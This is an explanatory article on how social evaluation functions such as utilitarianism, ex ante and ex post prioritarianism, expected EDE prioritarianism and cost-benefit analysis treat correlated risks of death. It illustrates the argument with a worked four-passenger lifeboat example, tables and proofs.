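# Which social evaluation functions are sensitive to correlation between individuals' risks

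## What does it mean for people's risks of death to be correlated?

A social evaluation function is a rule that ranks policies with uncertain results by how people may fare under them. Economists and philosophers use such functions to assess flood defences, air safety, epidemics and other matters where a government's choice changes who is likely to die. Perhaps the most common measure of such a risk is the expected number of deaths, which is the average of the possible death tolls weighted by their probabilities. This measure doesn't reflect whether people would die together or separately. For example, if a thousand drivers each run an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal crash, the expected number of deaths is one. It is also one for a village of a thousand people below a dam that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting and drowning them all. But zero, one or two of the drivers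 will probably die, while in the village there will almost certainly be no deaths, and otherwise there will be a thousand.

The villagers' risks are correlated, unlike the drivers'. Correlation is the degree to which people's good or bad outcomes occur together, though people often use the word loosely for any statistical dependence between one person's fate and another's. Some social evaluation functions rank the two situations as equally bad, some rank the villagers' as worse, and some rank it as better.

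### Three ways off a sinking boat

A much smaller case is enough to tell these functions apart. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) describes a sinking boat with four passengers and only one lifeboat, built for two. The skipper, whose code of honour requires him to go down with the boat, can hold a fair draw for the two seats, so that exactly two passengers live and two die. Or he can let all four climb in, in which case the overcrowded lifeboat has a 1/2 chance of sinking and drowning them all; otherwise all four survive. Each passenger has a 1/2 chance of death under either option.

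A third policy, not in the original, falls between these. Suppose the skipper also has four worn one-person rafts, each with a 1/2 chance of sinking, independently of the others. Each passenger's chance of death is again 1/2.

| Number of deaths | Draw | Rafts | Lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 4/16 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6/16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4/16 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
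| Expected deaths | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each passenger's chance of death | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The figures for the rafts come from counting the deaths in each of the 16 equally likely combinations of four rafts floating or sinking. One combination has no deaths, four have one death, six have two, four have three and one has four.

Gajdos and his co-authors see three attitudes one might take to the draw and the lifeboat. Someone who wants society to avoid catastrophes will prefer the draw, which rules out the death of all four. Someone who thinks it fairer for people to share a common fate will prefer the lifeboat. And someone with no concern either way about common fates will look only at the expected number of deaths and be indifferent. (The same paper also considers whether it is easier to die in company than alone, which is a separate thought.)

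### Outcomes, policies and prospects

An outcome is a full description of how things turn out for everyone. On the boat, this means who lives and who dies, so four passengers make 16 possible outcomes. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) models a policy as assigning an outcome to each possible state of the world, where each state has a fixed probability. The lifeboat has two states (it floats or it sinks), the draw has six (one for each pair who might lose) and the rafts have 16.

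Let a survivor's well-being be 81 and the well-being of someone who dies be 25. These numbers measure well-being over a whole life, so the 25 includes the years a passenger lived before drowning. They are also comparable between people, so 81 is as good for one passenger as for another. Both are perfect squares, which simplifies later calculations.

An individual prospect is one person's own probabilities of ending at each level of well-being, whatever happens to anyone else. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, build their theory on the same idea: a probability distribution over outcomes for the whole group determines a prospect for each person in it. On the boat every passenger has the same prospect under all three policies, namely an even chance of 81 and an even chance of 25. The expected value of that prospect, its average weighted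 by probability, is

½ × 81 + ½ × 25 = 53.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, takes expected well-being as the correct measure of a person's interests before the uncertainty resolves. Expected well-being contains less information than the prospect does, since a passenger certain of 53 has the same expected well-being as one with an even chance of 81 or 25, but a different prospect. Policies that give everyone the same prospect therefore also give everyone the same expected well-being, but the reverse can fail, and some social evaluation functions depend on this difference.

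The same four people exist in every outcome, and only their well-being counts. Fleurbaey suspects that much of the horror people feel at a risk to a whole population comes from the thought that later generations would never exist. If he is right, the boat example is a cleaner test than a story about a nuclear war, because the outcome doesn't affect whether anyone's descendants will exist.

### Why four prospects do not add up to a policy

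Knowing each person's risk of death is not enough to determine the probability distribution of the total number of deaths. Adler, Hammitt and Treich illustrate this with N people and N states, which we can take to be equally likely. Under one policy, exactly one person dies in each state, a different person each time. Under another, all N people die in one state and everyone survives in the others. Each person's chance of death is 1/N under both policies. With a million people, one death is certain under the first policy, while the second carries a one-in-a-million chance that all million die.

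A complete description of a policy on the boat gives a probability for each of the 16 possible sets of victims. Since these probabilities sum to 1, specifying them takes 15 numbers, or 2ⁿ − 1 for n people. The individual chances of death provide only n numbers. For thirty people, that is thirty numbers when more than a billion are needed. The full list of probabilities is the joint distribution, and correlation is a feature of it that can't be determined from any single person's prospect.

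For two people there is a simple way to measure this feature. If their chances of death are p₁ and p₂, then

P(both die) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation coefficient. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, use this formula to show that, with two people whose individual risks stay the same, a higher ρ always means a more spread-out death toll. On the boat each chance is 1/2 and the formula shrinks to (1 + ρ)/4. Call the passengers Ann, Bob, Cleo and Dan. On the lifeboat Ann and Bob both die with probability 1/2, so ρ = 1. On the rafts they both die with probability 1/4, so ρ = 0. In the draw they are one of six possible losing pairs and both die with probability 1/6, which makes ρ equal to −1/3. If Ann loses, Bob's odds improve a little, because only one more passenger has to lose.

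"More correlated" is harder to define for more than two people. Bernard and colleagues remark that if one risk is negatively correlated with two others, those two must be positively correlated with each other. This is true when the negative correlation is perfect, but not in general. In the draw, for example, all six pairs of passengers have a correlation of −1/3. Their main result for larger groups is correct. If everyone's individual risk is fixed, the death toll is most spread out when deaths are concentrated in the same states, and least spread out when the toll is as close to constant as whole numbers allow. So the lifeboat and the draw are the two extremes among all policies that give each passenger an even chance of death. The variance of the death toll, which measures how far it tends to fall from its average of 2, is 0 for the draw, 1 for the rafts and 4 for the lifeboat.

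Correlations between pairs also don't fully describe how risks are related in a larger group, as Bernard and colleagues show with an example of three people. In the boat example, suppose separate coin tosses decide whether Ann, Bob and Cleo die, and Dan then lives or dies according to whichever makes the total number of deaths even. Dan's chance of death is still 1/2, every pair of passengers is still uncorrelated, and the variance of the toll is the same as on the rafts. But the toll can no longer be 1 or 3. It is 0 with probability 1/8, 2 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/8, so all four are twice as likely to die together as they would be on the rafts.

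The distribution of the death toll does not fully determine the joint distribution. Suppose the skipper replaces the draw with one coin toss, which gives both seats either to Ann and Bob or to Cleo and Dan. Exactly two people still die, and each passenger still has an even chance. But Ann and Bob now always live or die together, which was not true in the draw. If they are the parents of a small child, that may matter a good deal. Most of the literature sets such cases aside by assuming that people differ in no relevant way except their exposure to risk, and the boat example uses the same assumption.

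Individual risks can also differ when the death toll is known. If the skipper gave the seats to Ann and Bob, exactly two people would die, but Cleo's and Dan's chances of death would be 1 and Ann's and Bob's would be 0. Gajdos and colleagues give an example in which a government can protect one of two cities from a hurricane or split its budget between them. The probability that half the population dies is the same whatever the government does, but only a split budget gives every resident the same risk. Whether people's chances should be equal is a question of risk equity. The three policies on the boat don't raise this question, because everyone's chance of death is equal in all of them.

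### Two orders of calculation

A social evaluation function turns a table of well-being, with a column for each person and a row for each state, into one value. Here is the table for the draw, in which each row has probability 1/6.

| Who loses the draw | Ann | Bob | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 25 | 25 | 81 | 81 |
| Ann and Cleo | 25 | 81 | 25 | 81 |
| Ann and Dan | 25 | 81 | 81 | 25 |
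| Bob and Cleo | 81 | 25 | 25 | 81 |
| Bob and Dan | 81 | 25 | 81 | 25 |
| Cleo and Dan | 81 | 81 | 25 | 25 |
| **Expected well-being** | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |

In the ex ante order, one works down the columns first, finding each person's expected well-being and then comparing or combining the four results. In the ex post order, one works along the rows first, putting a value on each possible final outcome for the whole group and then weighing those values by probability. The Latin labels refer to time, before and after the uncertainty resolves, but Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish the two approaches to equality by which step of the calculation comes first.

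In the boat example, the two orders give very different intermediate results. Working down the columns yields 53 for each of the four people under the draw, the rafts and the lifeboat, so the three policies are indistinguishable after that step. Working along the rows shows how they differ. The draw has two people at 81 and two at 25 in every row. The lifeboat has only two rows, one with everyone at 81 and the other with everyone at 25. The rafts have sixteen rows, fourteen of which contain both survivors and victims.

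Knowing whether a function is ex ante or ex post is not enough to tell whether it responds to correlation. An ex post function values each row before weighting by probability, so the differences between the policies are still present when it assigns values. But depending on how the function values each row, weighting by probability can cancel those differences completely.

### What a function must do to ignore correlation

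The question is which social evaluation functions must rank the draw, the rafts and the lifeboat as equal. A function must do so if its form forces the tie whatever levels of well-being replace 81 and 25. A tie that holds only for particular numbers might come from two opposing effects that happen to cancel out, such as a penalty for large disasters and a penalty for unequal outcomes.

A social evaluation function is insensitive to correlation if it ranks two policies as equally good whenever they give each person the same individual prospect. McCarthy and colleagues call this condition Anteriority. The three policies on the boat differ only in how the passengers' fates are correlated. They all give every passenger the same prospect, so any function that satisfies Anteriority ranks them equally.

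Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, finds the condition extremely natural, because if two policies give each person the same prospects for well-being, it is hard to see how the distribution of well-being could favour either. He still rejects the condition in its general form because it conflicts with other principles he considers more basic. But his counterexamples need infinitely many possible outcomes, and the boat case has only sixteen. The condition is consistent with those principles there, so whether to accept it depends on whether it matters that people live or die together.

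## Why do utilitarian and standard prioritarian views ignore correlation?

Utilitarianism values an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being. Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian therefore puts each person's well-being through a function g, which rises more and more slowly, before adding up the results. When outcomes are uncertain, g can apply either to the well-being people end up with (ex post prioritarianism) or to the well-being they can expect (ex ante prioritarianism). Adler and colleagues use these two versions and utilitarianism as their benchmarks. With w₁ for the first person's well-being, w₂ for the second's and so on, and E for expected value, a policy's score is

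- under utilitarianism, E[w₁ + … + wₙ];
- under ex post prioritarianism, E[g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)];
- under ex ante prioritarianism, g(E[w₁]) + … + g(E[wₙ]).

Let g be the square root. A survivor's 81 then counts as 9 and a victim's 25 counts as 5, so saving someone's life adds 4. The same gain of 56 units would add only about 2.7 for someone already at 81. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, uses a family of such functions, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, in which a single parameter sets how much priority the worse off receive. The square root gives them fairly mild priority, but nothing below depends on this choice.

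On the boat, the value of an outcome depends only on how many passengers die:

| Number of deaths | Total well-being | Total of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 36 |
| 1 | 268 | 32 |
| 2 | 212 | 28 |
| 3 | 156 | 24 |
| 4 | 100 | 20 |

Each further death takes 56 off the total in the middle column and 4 off the total in the right-hand column, however many people have already died. The average score therefore depends only on the average number of deaths, which is 2 under all three policies. The utilitarian score is 212 for the draw, the rafts and the lifeboat alike, and the ex post prioritarian score is 28. For ex ante prioritarianism the calculation is even shorter. Every passenger's expected well-being is 53, so each policy scores 4 × √53, or about 29.1. (It means nothing that 29.1 is more than 28, because a score is only comparable with other scores from the same function.)

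### Adding along the rows or down the columns

Behind the first two ties is a fact about probability: the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Let πₛ be the probability of state s, and let w₁ₛ be the first person's well-being in that state. Then

Σₛ πₛ [g(w₁ₛ) + … + g(wₙₛ)] = Σₛ πₛ g(w₁ₛ) + … + Σₛ πₛ g(wₙₛ).

Ex post prioritarianism values each outcome by adding up people's transformed well-being, then takes the expected value across outcomes. Because the order of addition doesn't affect the total, we get the same score by calculating each person's expected transformed well-being first and then adding across people. Each term in this second sum depends only on one person's prospect, meaning their possible levels of well-being and the probabilities of those levels. The score therefore doesn't depend on how people's risks are correlated. The same is true of utilitarianism,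 which is the special case where well-being is left untransformed.

This step doesn't require people's risks to be independent, because Ann's survival adds the same amount to a sum whether or not Bob survives. The amount it adds to a product does depend on whether Bob survives, so the corresponding rule for products fails when risks are correlated. If a function multiplied Ann's well-being by Bob's, the expected product would be about 2,548 for the draw, 2,809 for the rafts and 3,593 for the lifeboat. Only the figure for the rafts equals 53 × 53.

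### Only sums will do

Other functions might value outcomes differently, for example by subtracting a penalty for inequality or for the death of everyone on board. Suppose a view gives each outcome a value W, which can be any function of everyone's well-being, and ranks policies by the expected value of W. The view ignores correlation exactly when W is additively separable, meaning that W is a sum of one term per person, each depending only on that person's well-being.

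The argument from rows and columns shows that an additively separable W always ignores correlation. The converse needs only two people and a coin. Let a and a′ be two possible levels of well-being for Ann, and b and b′ two possible levels for Bob. One policy leads to (a, b) on heads and (a′, b′) on tails. Another leads to (a, b′) on heads and (a′, b) on tails. Ann has an even chance of a or a′ under both policies, and Bob has an even chance of b or b′, so a view that ignores correlation must rank the policies equally. Multiplying both expected values by two gives

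W(a, b) + W(a′, b′) = W(a, b′) + W(a′, b).

Now keep a′ and b′ constant as reference levels and let a and b vary. Rearranging the equation gives

W(a, b) = W(a, b′) + [W(a′, b) − W(a′, b′)].

The first term on the right depends only on Ann's well-being and the bracket depends only on Bob's, so W is a sum of the required kind.

A similar comparison works for any number of people. Choose a reference level r, and let x be any outcome, in which person i has well-being xᵢ. One policy leads to x with probability 1/n and otherwise leaves everyone at r. Another policy picks one of the n people at random, gives that person their level from x and leaves everyone else at r. Person i has a 1/n chance of xᵢ and is otherwise at r under both policies. If they are equally good, then

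W(x) = W(only person 1 at x₁) + … + W(only person n at xₙ) − (n − 1)W(r),

which is again one term per person, plus a constant.

If the view is also impartial, so that swapping Ann's and Bob's well-being doesn't change W, the terms must all use the same function, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking. Only the shape of that function is left to choose. A straight line gives utilitarianism, and a curve that rises ever more slowly gives ex post prioritarianism.

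This theorem came out of work on individual decisions, and had nothing to do with ethics. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, considers one person choosing between options that have several attributes, such as a bridge with a cost and a completion time. He shows that if this person maximises expected utility, and is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities for each attribute taken separately, then the person's utility function is a sum with one term per attribute. One of his exercises applies the coin-toss test to the bridge. It compares an even chance of $100 million and four years, or some other cost and time, with an even chance of the same figures paired the other way round. Replacing attributes with people turns this into the theorem about W. (John Harsanyi's better-known argument for utilitarianism also arrives at a sum, but from premises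 about individual and social preferences.)

Fishburn had already published the idea in a 1965 article, *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. People were rating candidates and products by adding up scores on separate criteria, and the article defined the independence between criteria that such methods rely on. The proof doesn't assume that the utility function is continuous or smooth, so the theorem also covers a W that drops suddenly when the last survivor dies, which someone who wants to avoid catastrophes might well propose. Such a W isn't a sum of individual terms, so it must respond to correlation in some cases.

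The coin-toss test works only when all four combinations of well-being are possible. Fishburn gives a case with six possible outcomes in which there is no pair of gambles to test, so every utility function passes, including some that aren't sums. A stronger requirement is indifference between any two gambles that have the same probability distribution for each attribute. With finitely many outcomes, this requirement implies that utility is a sum even when some combinations are missing. On the boat, all 16 combinations of survivors and victims are possible, so the simple test is enough.

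For correlation not to matter, W itself has to be a sum across individuals. Two functions can rank all certain outcomes the same way and still rank risky prospects differently, as happens when Adler and colleagues apply a further nonlinear function to the total before averaging over outcomes.

### Why ex ante prioritarianism gets there without the theorem

Ex ante prioritarianism doesn't rank policies by the expected value of any W. Suppose the skipper gives the two seats to Ann and Bob without a draw. Each person's expected well-being is then their actual well-being, and the policy scores 9 + 9 + 5 + 5 = 28. Giving the seats to any other pair also scores 28. The draw selects one of these six allocations at random, yet it scores 29.1. If the ranking followed the expected value of some W, the six allocations would all have the same W, and the draw would rank equal to them because its expected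 W is their average.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and ex ante prioritarianism ignores correlation for a simpler reason. It first reduces each person's column of the table to an expected value, which discards the information about who dies with whom. The draw, the rafts and the lifeboat would still tie however the expected values were combined, whether by multiplying them together or by considering only the lowest. Additive separability determines whether a view is sensitive to correlation only if the view values whole outcomes and then averages those values.

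### What regulators gain

Adler uses the name "Decomposability" for Anteriority, the condition that two policies are equally good if each person has the same prospect under both. In earlier work he called it "correlation-insensitivity". He illustrates it with an example of four people and two policies, each with two equally likely outcomes.

| Policy and outcome | Ariella | Brianna | Caleb | Dev |
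|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P, heads | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Policy P, tails | 10 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Policy P*, heads | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Policy P*, tails | 50 | 50 | 70 | 100 |

Ariella has an even chance of 10 or 50 under both P and P*, and each of the other three people also has the same prospects under both policies. Decomposability therefore requires the policies to be ranked equally. They are tied under all three benchmark functions, each scoring 210 under utilitarianism and, using square roots, about 28.1 under ex post prioritarianism and 28.6 under ex ante prioritarianism. But everyone has an even chance of ending up equally well off under P, and no chance of this under P*. Someone who values equality in the final outcome therefore has a reason to reject decomposability.

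Adler's case for Decomposability in this part of his book is mainly practical, and he calls it a "tractability" axiom. A regulator who accepts it doesn't have to estimate the probability of every possible combination of deaths, only a prospect for each person or, in practice, for each group of similar people. Adler would group people by age, and perhaps also by education, place of residence, earlier health and other characteristics that help predict how long and how well they live. Demographers already publish survival rates by age in life tables. The analyst combines these with estimates of income or health in each year of life, and doesn't need to know whether the people in a group would die in the same week or decades apart.

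A further condition, which Adler calls Policy Separability, is that if someone's prospect is the same under both policies, the ranking of the policies must not depend on what that prospect is. This allows a regulator to ignore everyone the policies don't affect, including people who are already dead. Policy Separability is stronger than Decomposability. Adler's example of a function that satisfies only Decomposability ranks people by expected well-being and gives more weight to those lower down. This function ignores correlation, but a person whom the policies don't affect can still change which policy ranks higher, because that person's place in the order affects the weights given to others.

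All three benchmark functions satisfy both conditions, so the value of protecting one person doesn't depend on what happens to the others. If a better life jacket raised Ann's chance of survival by one percentage point, it would add 0.56 to the utilitarian score, 0.04 to the ex post prioritarian score and about 0.038 to the ex ante prioritarian score. These figures are the same whether the other three passengers are on rafts, in the lifeboat or waiting for the result of a draw. A regulator can therefore calculate the benefit of a safety measure one person at a time and add up the results.

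None of this is evidence that correlation is morally unimportant. If it matters whether people die together, evaluations that satisfy Decomposability are wrong, even though they are easier to calculate.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Governments rarely use any of these three functions to assess safety rules. They more often use cost-benefit analysis, usually unweighted, so a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. Adler and colleagues describe a version in which the analyst finds, for each person, the change in wealth under existing arrangements that would be exactly as good for them as the proposed policy, then adds up these amounts. In the standard model, each amount depends on the person's own wealth and chance of survival, so the total, like the ex ante prioritarian score, depends only on individual prospects.

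For small risks, the calculation uses the "value per statistical life", the rate at which a person would trade money for a lower chance of death. In theory this rate differs between people and is higher for the rich, but Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, report that analyses of domestic policies almost always use one figure for everyone. If that figure is $10 million, removing a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is worth $10,000 per person, or $10 million for a thousand people. This total is the same for the thousand drivers with independent risks and the thousand villagers below the dam.

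Hammitt and Treich reach the same result when they compare one certain death, chosen at random among N identical people, with a 1/N chance that all N die. Cost-benefit analysis, utilitarianism and both kinds of prioritarianism rank the two equally. Each method adds up amounts that each depend on only one person's prospect. Their agreement here doesn't come from a shared view about who should have priority, since they differ on much else, including whether a richer person's safety is worth more.

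### When one person's death harms another

So far every survivor has had a well-being of 81, regardless of who else lived. In reality people grieve, and some depend on others for care or income. Two policies can then give people the same probabilities of death but different prospects for well-being.

Hammitt and Treich recall the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a family may prefer to fly together on one plane. Separate flights make it less likely that the whole family will die, but more likely that at least one of them will, leaving the others to mourn.

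The same thing can happen on the boat. Suppose Ann and Bob are a couple, and if only one of them survives, the survivor's well-being is 64 instead of 81. Cleo and Dan are still strangers to everyone.

| | Draw | Rafts | Lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ann and Bob both live | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that Ann lives and Bob dies | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Ann's chance of death | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
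| Ann's expected well-being | 47.3 | 48.75 | 53 |
| Utilitarian score | 200.7 | 203.5 | 212 |
| Ex post prioritarian score | 27.3 | 27.5 | 28 |
| Ex ante prioritarian score | 28.3 | 28.5 | 29.1 |

All three functions now rank the lifeboat first and the draw last. This doesn't violate Decomposability, because Ann and Bob no longer have the same prospects under the three policies. Nor do large death tolls as such now raise the scores. If the skipper replaces the draw with the single coin toss between the two pairs, exactly two people still die, but nobody is bereaved and the utilitarian score returns to 212.

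Adler calls these cases "interdependent fates". In his example, Darsh's health in any given year will be better if Mario, who may be his spouse, relative or friend, is still alive, so the analyst can't work out Darsh's prospect from Darsh's survival rates alone. Adler proposes estimating the probabilities of the four combinations in which each man is alive or dead, then using them to work out how likely Darsh is to be in better or worse health if he survives. For Ann, the corresponding figure is her chance of still having Bob if she survives, which is 1 on the lifeboat, 1/2 on the rafts and 1/3 in the draw. Once the analyst has put these figures into everyone's prospects, the benchmark formulas apply as before.

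To do this for a whole population, Adler divides it into groups such that nobody's well-being depends on how long anyone outside their group lives. That looks harder than he suggests. Darsh's friend has a sister, who has a husband, and following these ties would soon put most of the country in one group. But the analyst doesn't need such groups. Darsh's prospect depends on when he dies and when the people who matter to him die, so joint probabilities for that small circle are enough, and the analyst can use a different circle for his friend's sister. Regulators therefore lose only part of the convenience of Decomposability.

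Adler also allows for a connection without grief or lost income. On some theories, a person's well-being consists partly in getting what they want, and Darsh may want Mario to live. Mario's death would then make Darsh's life go worse even if Darsh never heard about it. The calculation is the same, though Mario's survival is now part of Darsh's well-being instead of a cause of it.

Grief makes correlation matter only in some cases. Suppose each passenger has one close friend on shore, who is in no danger and knows nobody else on board. Each friend has an even chance of bereavement under all three policies, so including the friends lowers every policy's score by the same amount. But suppose Ann and Bob's mother is also on shore. With the lifeboat, she will lose both children or neither, while with the draw she has a 2/3 chance of losing exactly one. Her expected well-being is higher with the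 draw if losing both would be more than twice as bad for her as losing one, and higher with the lifeboat if it would be less than twice as bad.

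## Can a prioritarian view still be sensitive to correlation?

Prioritarians usually define their view only as a ranking of final outcomes by the sum of everyone's transformed well-being. Squaring all the sums wouldn't change this ranking. But it would change their averages across possible outcomes, and the ranking of policies under uncertainty can depend on those averages.

A prioritarian who accepts expected utility theory, as the term is used here, ranks policies by the expected value of some measure of how good each outcome is. *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2023) shows that this measure can be any increasing function of the prioritarian sum. Ex post prioritarianism uses the sum as it stands, and Alexandrie finds that much of the literature overlooks the other options. Every view that uses a curved function of the sum responds to correlation, because such a function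 is not a sum of one term per person.

### Averaging equally distributed equivalents

The best known of them is expected EDE prioritarianism. EDE stands for "equally distributed equivalent", the level of well-being that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. To score a policy, one finds the EDE of each possible outcome and averages these levels, weighting each by the probability of its outcome.

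Every outcome of the draw leaves two passengers at 81 and two at 25. Their square roots are 9, 9, 5 and 5, which average 7. If everyone had 49, the average square root would also be 7, so the EDE is 49. The plain average of well-being is 53, so the inequality is as bad as a loss of 4 units per passenger. With d deaths, the average square root is 9 − d and the EDE is (9 − d)².

| Number of deaths | EDE | Loss from the latest death |
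|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | |
| 1 | 64 | 17 |
| 2 | 49 | 15 |
| 3 | 36 | 13 |
| 4 | 25 | 11 |

The draw always leads to two deaths, so it scores 49. The lifeboat scores (81 + 25)/2 = 53. For the rafts, the average over the 16 combinations is

(81 + 4 × 64 + 6 × 49 + 4 × 36 + 25)/16 = 50.

The expected value of a square is the square of the expected value plus the variance. The expected number of deaths is 2 under all three policies, so

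E[(9 − d)²] = (9 − 2)² + Var(d) = 49 + Var(d),

and the variances of 0, 1 and 4 give 49, 50 and 53 again. Among policies that give every passenger an even chance of death, this view ranks the one with the most spread-out death toll highest.

This is because each further death in the same outcome lowers the EDE by less than the one before, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Four deaths in one outcome lower the EDE by 56, while one death in each of four outcomes lowers it by 17 each time, or 68 in total. This would happen with any prioritarian function, because g flattens as well-being rises, so its inverse, which turns an average of g back into a level of well-being, steepens.

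The formula with the variance holds only for square roots. Logarithms give more priority to the worse off, and with them the EDE is the geometric mean. The draw then scores 45, the rafts about 47 and the lifeboat 53. The lifeboat scores 53 with any function, because everyone on it always ends up equally well off.

Correlation also matters when people are unequal to begin with. In an example from Adler, Raj's lifetime well-being is 100 if he survives and 36 if he dies now, while Sadie's is 144 or 64. Each has a 50% chance of surviving.

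| | Both survive | Only Sadie survives | Only Raj survives | Both die | Expected EDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDE of the outcome | 121 | 81 | 81 | 49 | |
| Correlated survival | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 85 |
| Independent survival | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 83 |
| Anti-correlated survival | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 81 |

Utilitarianism and the other two prioritarian views give all three policies the same score. But Raj's survival raises the EDE by 40 if Sadie survives and by only 32 if she dies, so his survival adds more, on average, when it coincides with hers. This is true even though a common fate doesn't make them equal here, since Sadie is better off than Raj whether they both live or both die.

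### Three conditions that lead to the EDE

A prioritarian could apply many other functions to the sum, so this one needs a defence. Fleurbaey derives it from three conditions, none of which refers to correlation. To see how they work, suppose the skipper can also have all the passengers cling to the wreckage until a ship comes. They are certain to survive, but lasting harm from the cold will leave each of them at 52.

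| | Draw | Lifeboat | Wreckage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each passenger's expected well-being | 53 | 53 | 52 |
| Ex ante prioritarian score | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.8 |
| Ex post prioritarian score | 28 | 28 | 28.8 |
| Expected EDE | 49 | 53 | 52 |

Under Fleurbaey's version of Dominance, a policy is better if it has the better outcome in every state of the world. Ex ante prioritarianism violates this. It ranks the draw above the wreckage, even though the draw leads to an outcome with a prioritarian sum of 28 whoever loses, and the wreckage has a sum of 28.8. Fleurbaey asks us to imagine an omniscient being who shares our values and knows which state is the actual one. We don't know which state that is, but we do know that this being would choose the wreckage, so it would be strange for us to choose the draw.

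Pareto for equal risk applies only to policies under which everyone ends up equally well off, whatever happens. Under this principle, the better of two such policies is the one with higher expected well-being. Ex post prioritarianism violates the principle by ranking the wreckage above the lifeboat. The four passengers always end up as well off as each other under either policy, and each has higher expected well-being with the lifeboat. A group certain to share one fate is much like a single person taking a risk, and Fleurbaey sees no reason for society to be more cautious than that person would be.

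Pareto for no risk requires that if one certain outcome is better for everyone than another, it is better overall. Every view discussed so far satisfies this principle. The principle rules out, for example, an egalitarianism extreme enough to rank all four passengers at 24 above three survivors at 81 and one victim at 25.

The proof replaces unequal outcomes with equal ones. By Pareto for no risk, each outcome has only one EDE, because two different levels that were both as good as the outcome would be as good as each other, but the higher level is better for everyone. The possible outcomes of the rafts are as good as everyone having 81, 64, 49, 36 or 25. Lowering each of these levels by 0.1 gives a substitute policy in which everyone is always equal and expects 49.9. By Dominance, the rafts are at least as good as this policy. Similarly, the draw is no better than a policy that gives everyone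 49.1 for certain. By Pareto for equal risk, the policy with an expected 49.9 is better than the one with 49.1, so the rafts are better than the draw. With a small enough adjustment, the same steps work for any two policies whose expected EDEs differ.

The conditions don't require society to maximise the expected value of anything. Expected values appear in the argument only because expected well-being measures each person's interests.

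Utilitarianism also satisfies all three conditions, with average well-being as its EDE. It is the only impartial view that satisfies them and ignores correlation, assuming that small changes in well-being never make the ranking jump. By the theorem in the last section, such a view's EDE must be a sum of terms f(w), one for each of the n people, with the same f for everyone. If everyone has x, the EDE is x, so n × f(x) = x. This means that f(x) = x/n, and the sum is the average. Any view that satisfies Fleurbaey's conditions and gives some priority to the worse off must therefore be sensitive to correlation, including whether people die together.

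Fleurbaey explains this by what the evaluator knows. In the draw, no passenger knows whether she will live, but the skipper knows that two will live and two will die. He doesn't know which two, but that makes no difference to an impartial judge. If he could instead guarantee everyone a well-being of 53, each passenger would have the same expected well-being as in the draw, but they would be indifferent only because they don't know who will lose. The two who are going to lose would much prefer the guarantee if they knew. On the lifeboat, the skipper knows no more than the passengers, so he has no such reason to overrule their assessment of their own prospects.

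Fleurbaey applies this to a hazard that threatens two people in a larger group, each with an even chance of death. With the figures from the boat example and two bystanders at 81, removing the hazard raises the expected EDE by 17 if exactly one person is sure to die, by 16.5 if the risks are independent, and by 16 if the two live or die together. He finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is less acceptable than one that may well kill nobody. He admits that preferring a common fate to independent risks is less intuitive.

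### Is equal risk a special case?

Adler doubts that Pareto for equal risk is worth accepting, given what it implies. Suppose a gamble gives everyone a 99% chance of a well-being level of 10 and a 1% chance of 4,100, while the alternative gives everyone 50 for certain. Everyone's expected well-being is 50.9 with the gamble, so the condition favours it, although it will almost certainly leave everybody worse off. That is uncomfortable, but no more so than it would be for one person choosing alone. The example casts doubt on expected well-being as a measure of anyone's interests, and both sides of this dispute accept that measure.

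Alexandrie defends the EDE view with a case from the philosopher Toby Ord. One policy gives two people an even chance of both having 4 or both having 100. Another gives one of them 36 and the other 49 for certain. Ex post prioritarianism, using square roots, ranks the second policy higher, by 13 to 12, although it is less equal and gives both people less in expectation. Expected EDE prioritarianism ranks the first policy higher, by 52 to 42.25.

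Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug had replied that prioritarians place no intrinsic weight on inequality, so Ord's case should trouble them no more than any other conflict with people's expected well-being. As Alexandrie points out, a utilitarian could use the same reasoning to dismiss every complaint about unfair distributions. And many people became prioritarians because they wanted a more equal distribution.

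David McCarthy takes prioritarianism to include further principles, which the EDE view can't satisfy. Alexandrie considers them optional. If McCarthy is right, the EDE view shouldn't be called prioritarian, but Fleurbaey's argument for it would be no weaker.

### The fully informed adviser

Expected EDE prioritarianism violates Decomposability, so it is harder to apply than its rivals. Adler warns that assuming people's risks are independent would seldom be safe. He suggests assigning a probability to every possible combination of lifespans, but knows of no one who has worked out how to do this in practice. The task is easier with square roots, because squaring the average produces only terms that involve one or two people. The analyst therefore needs joint probabilities only for pairs of people.

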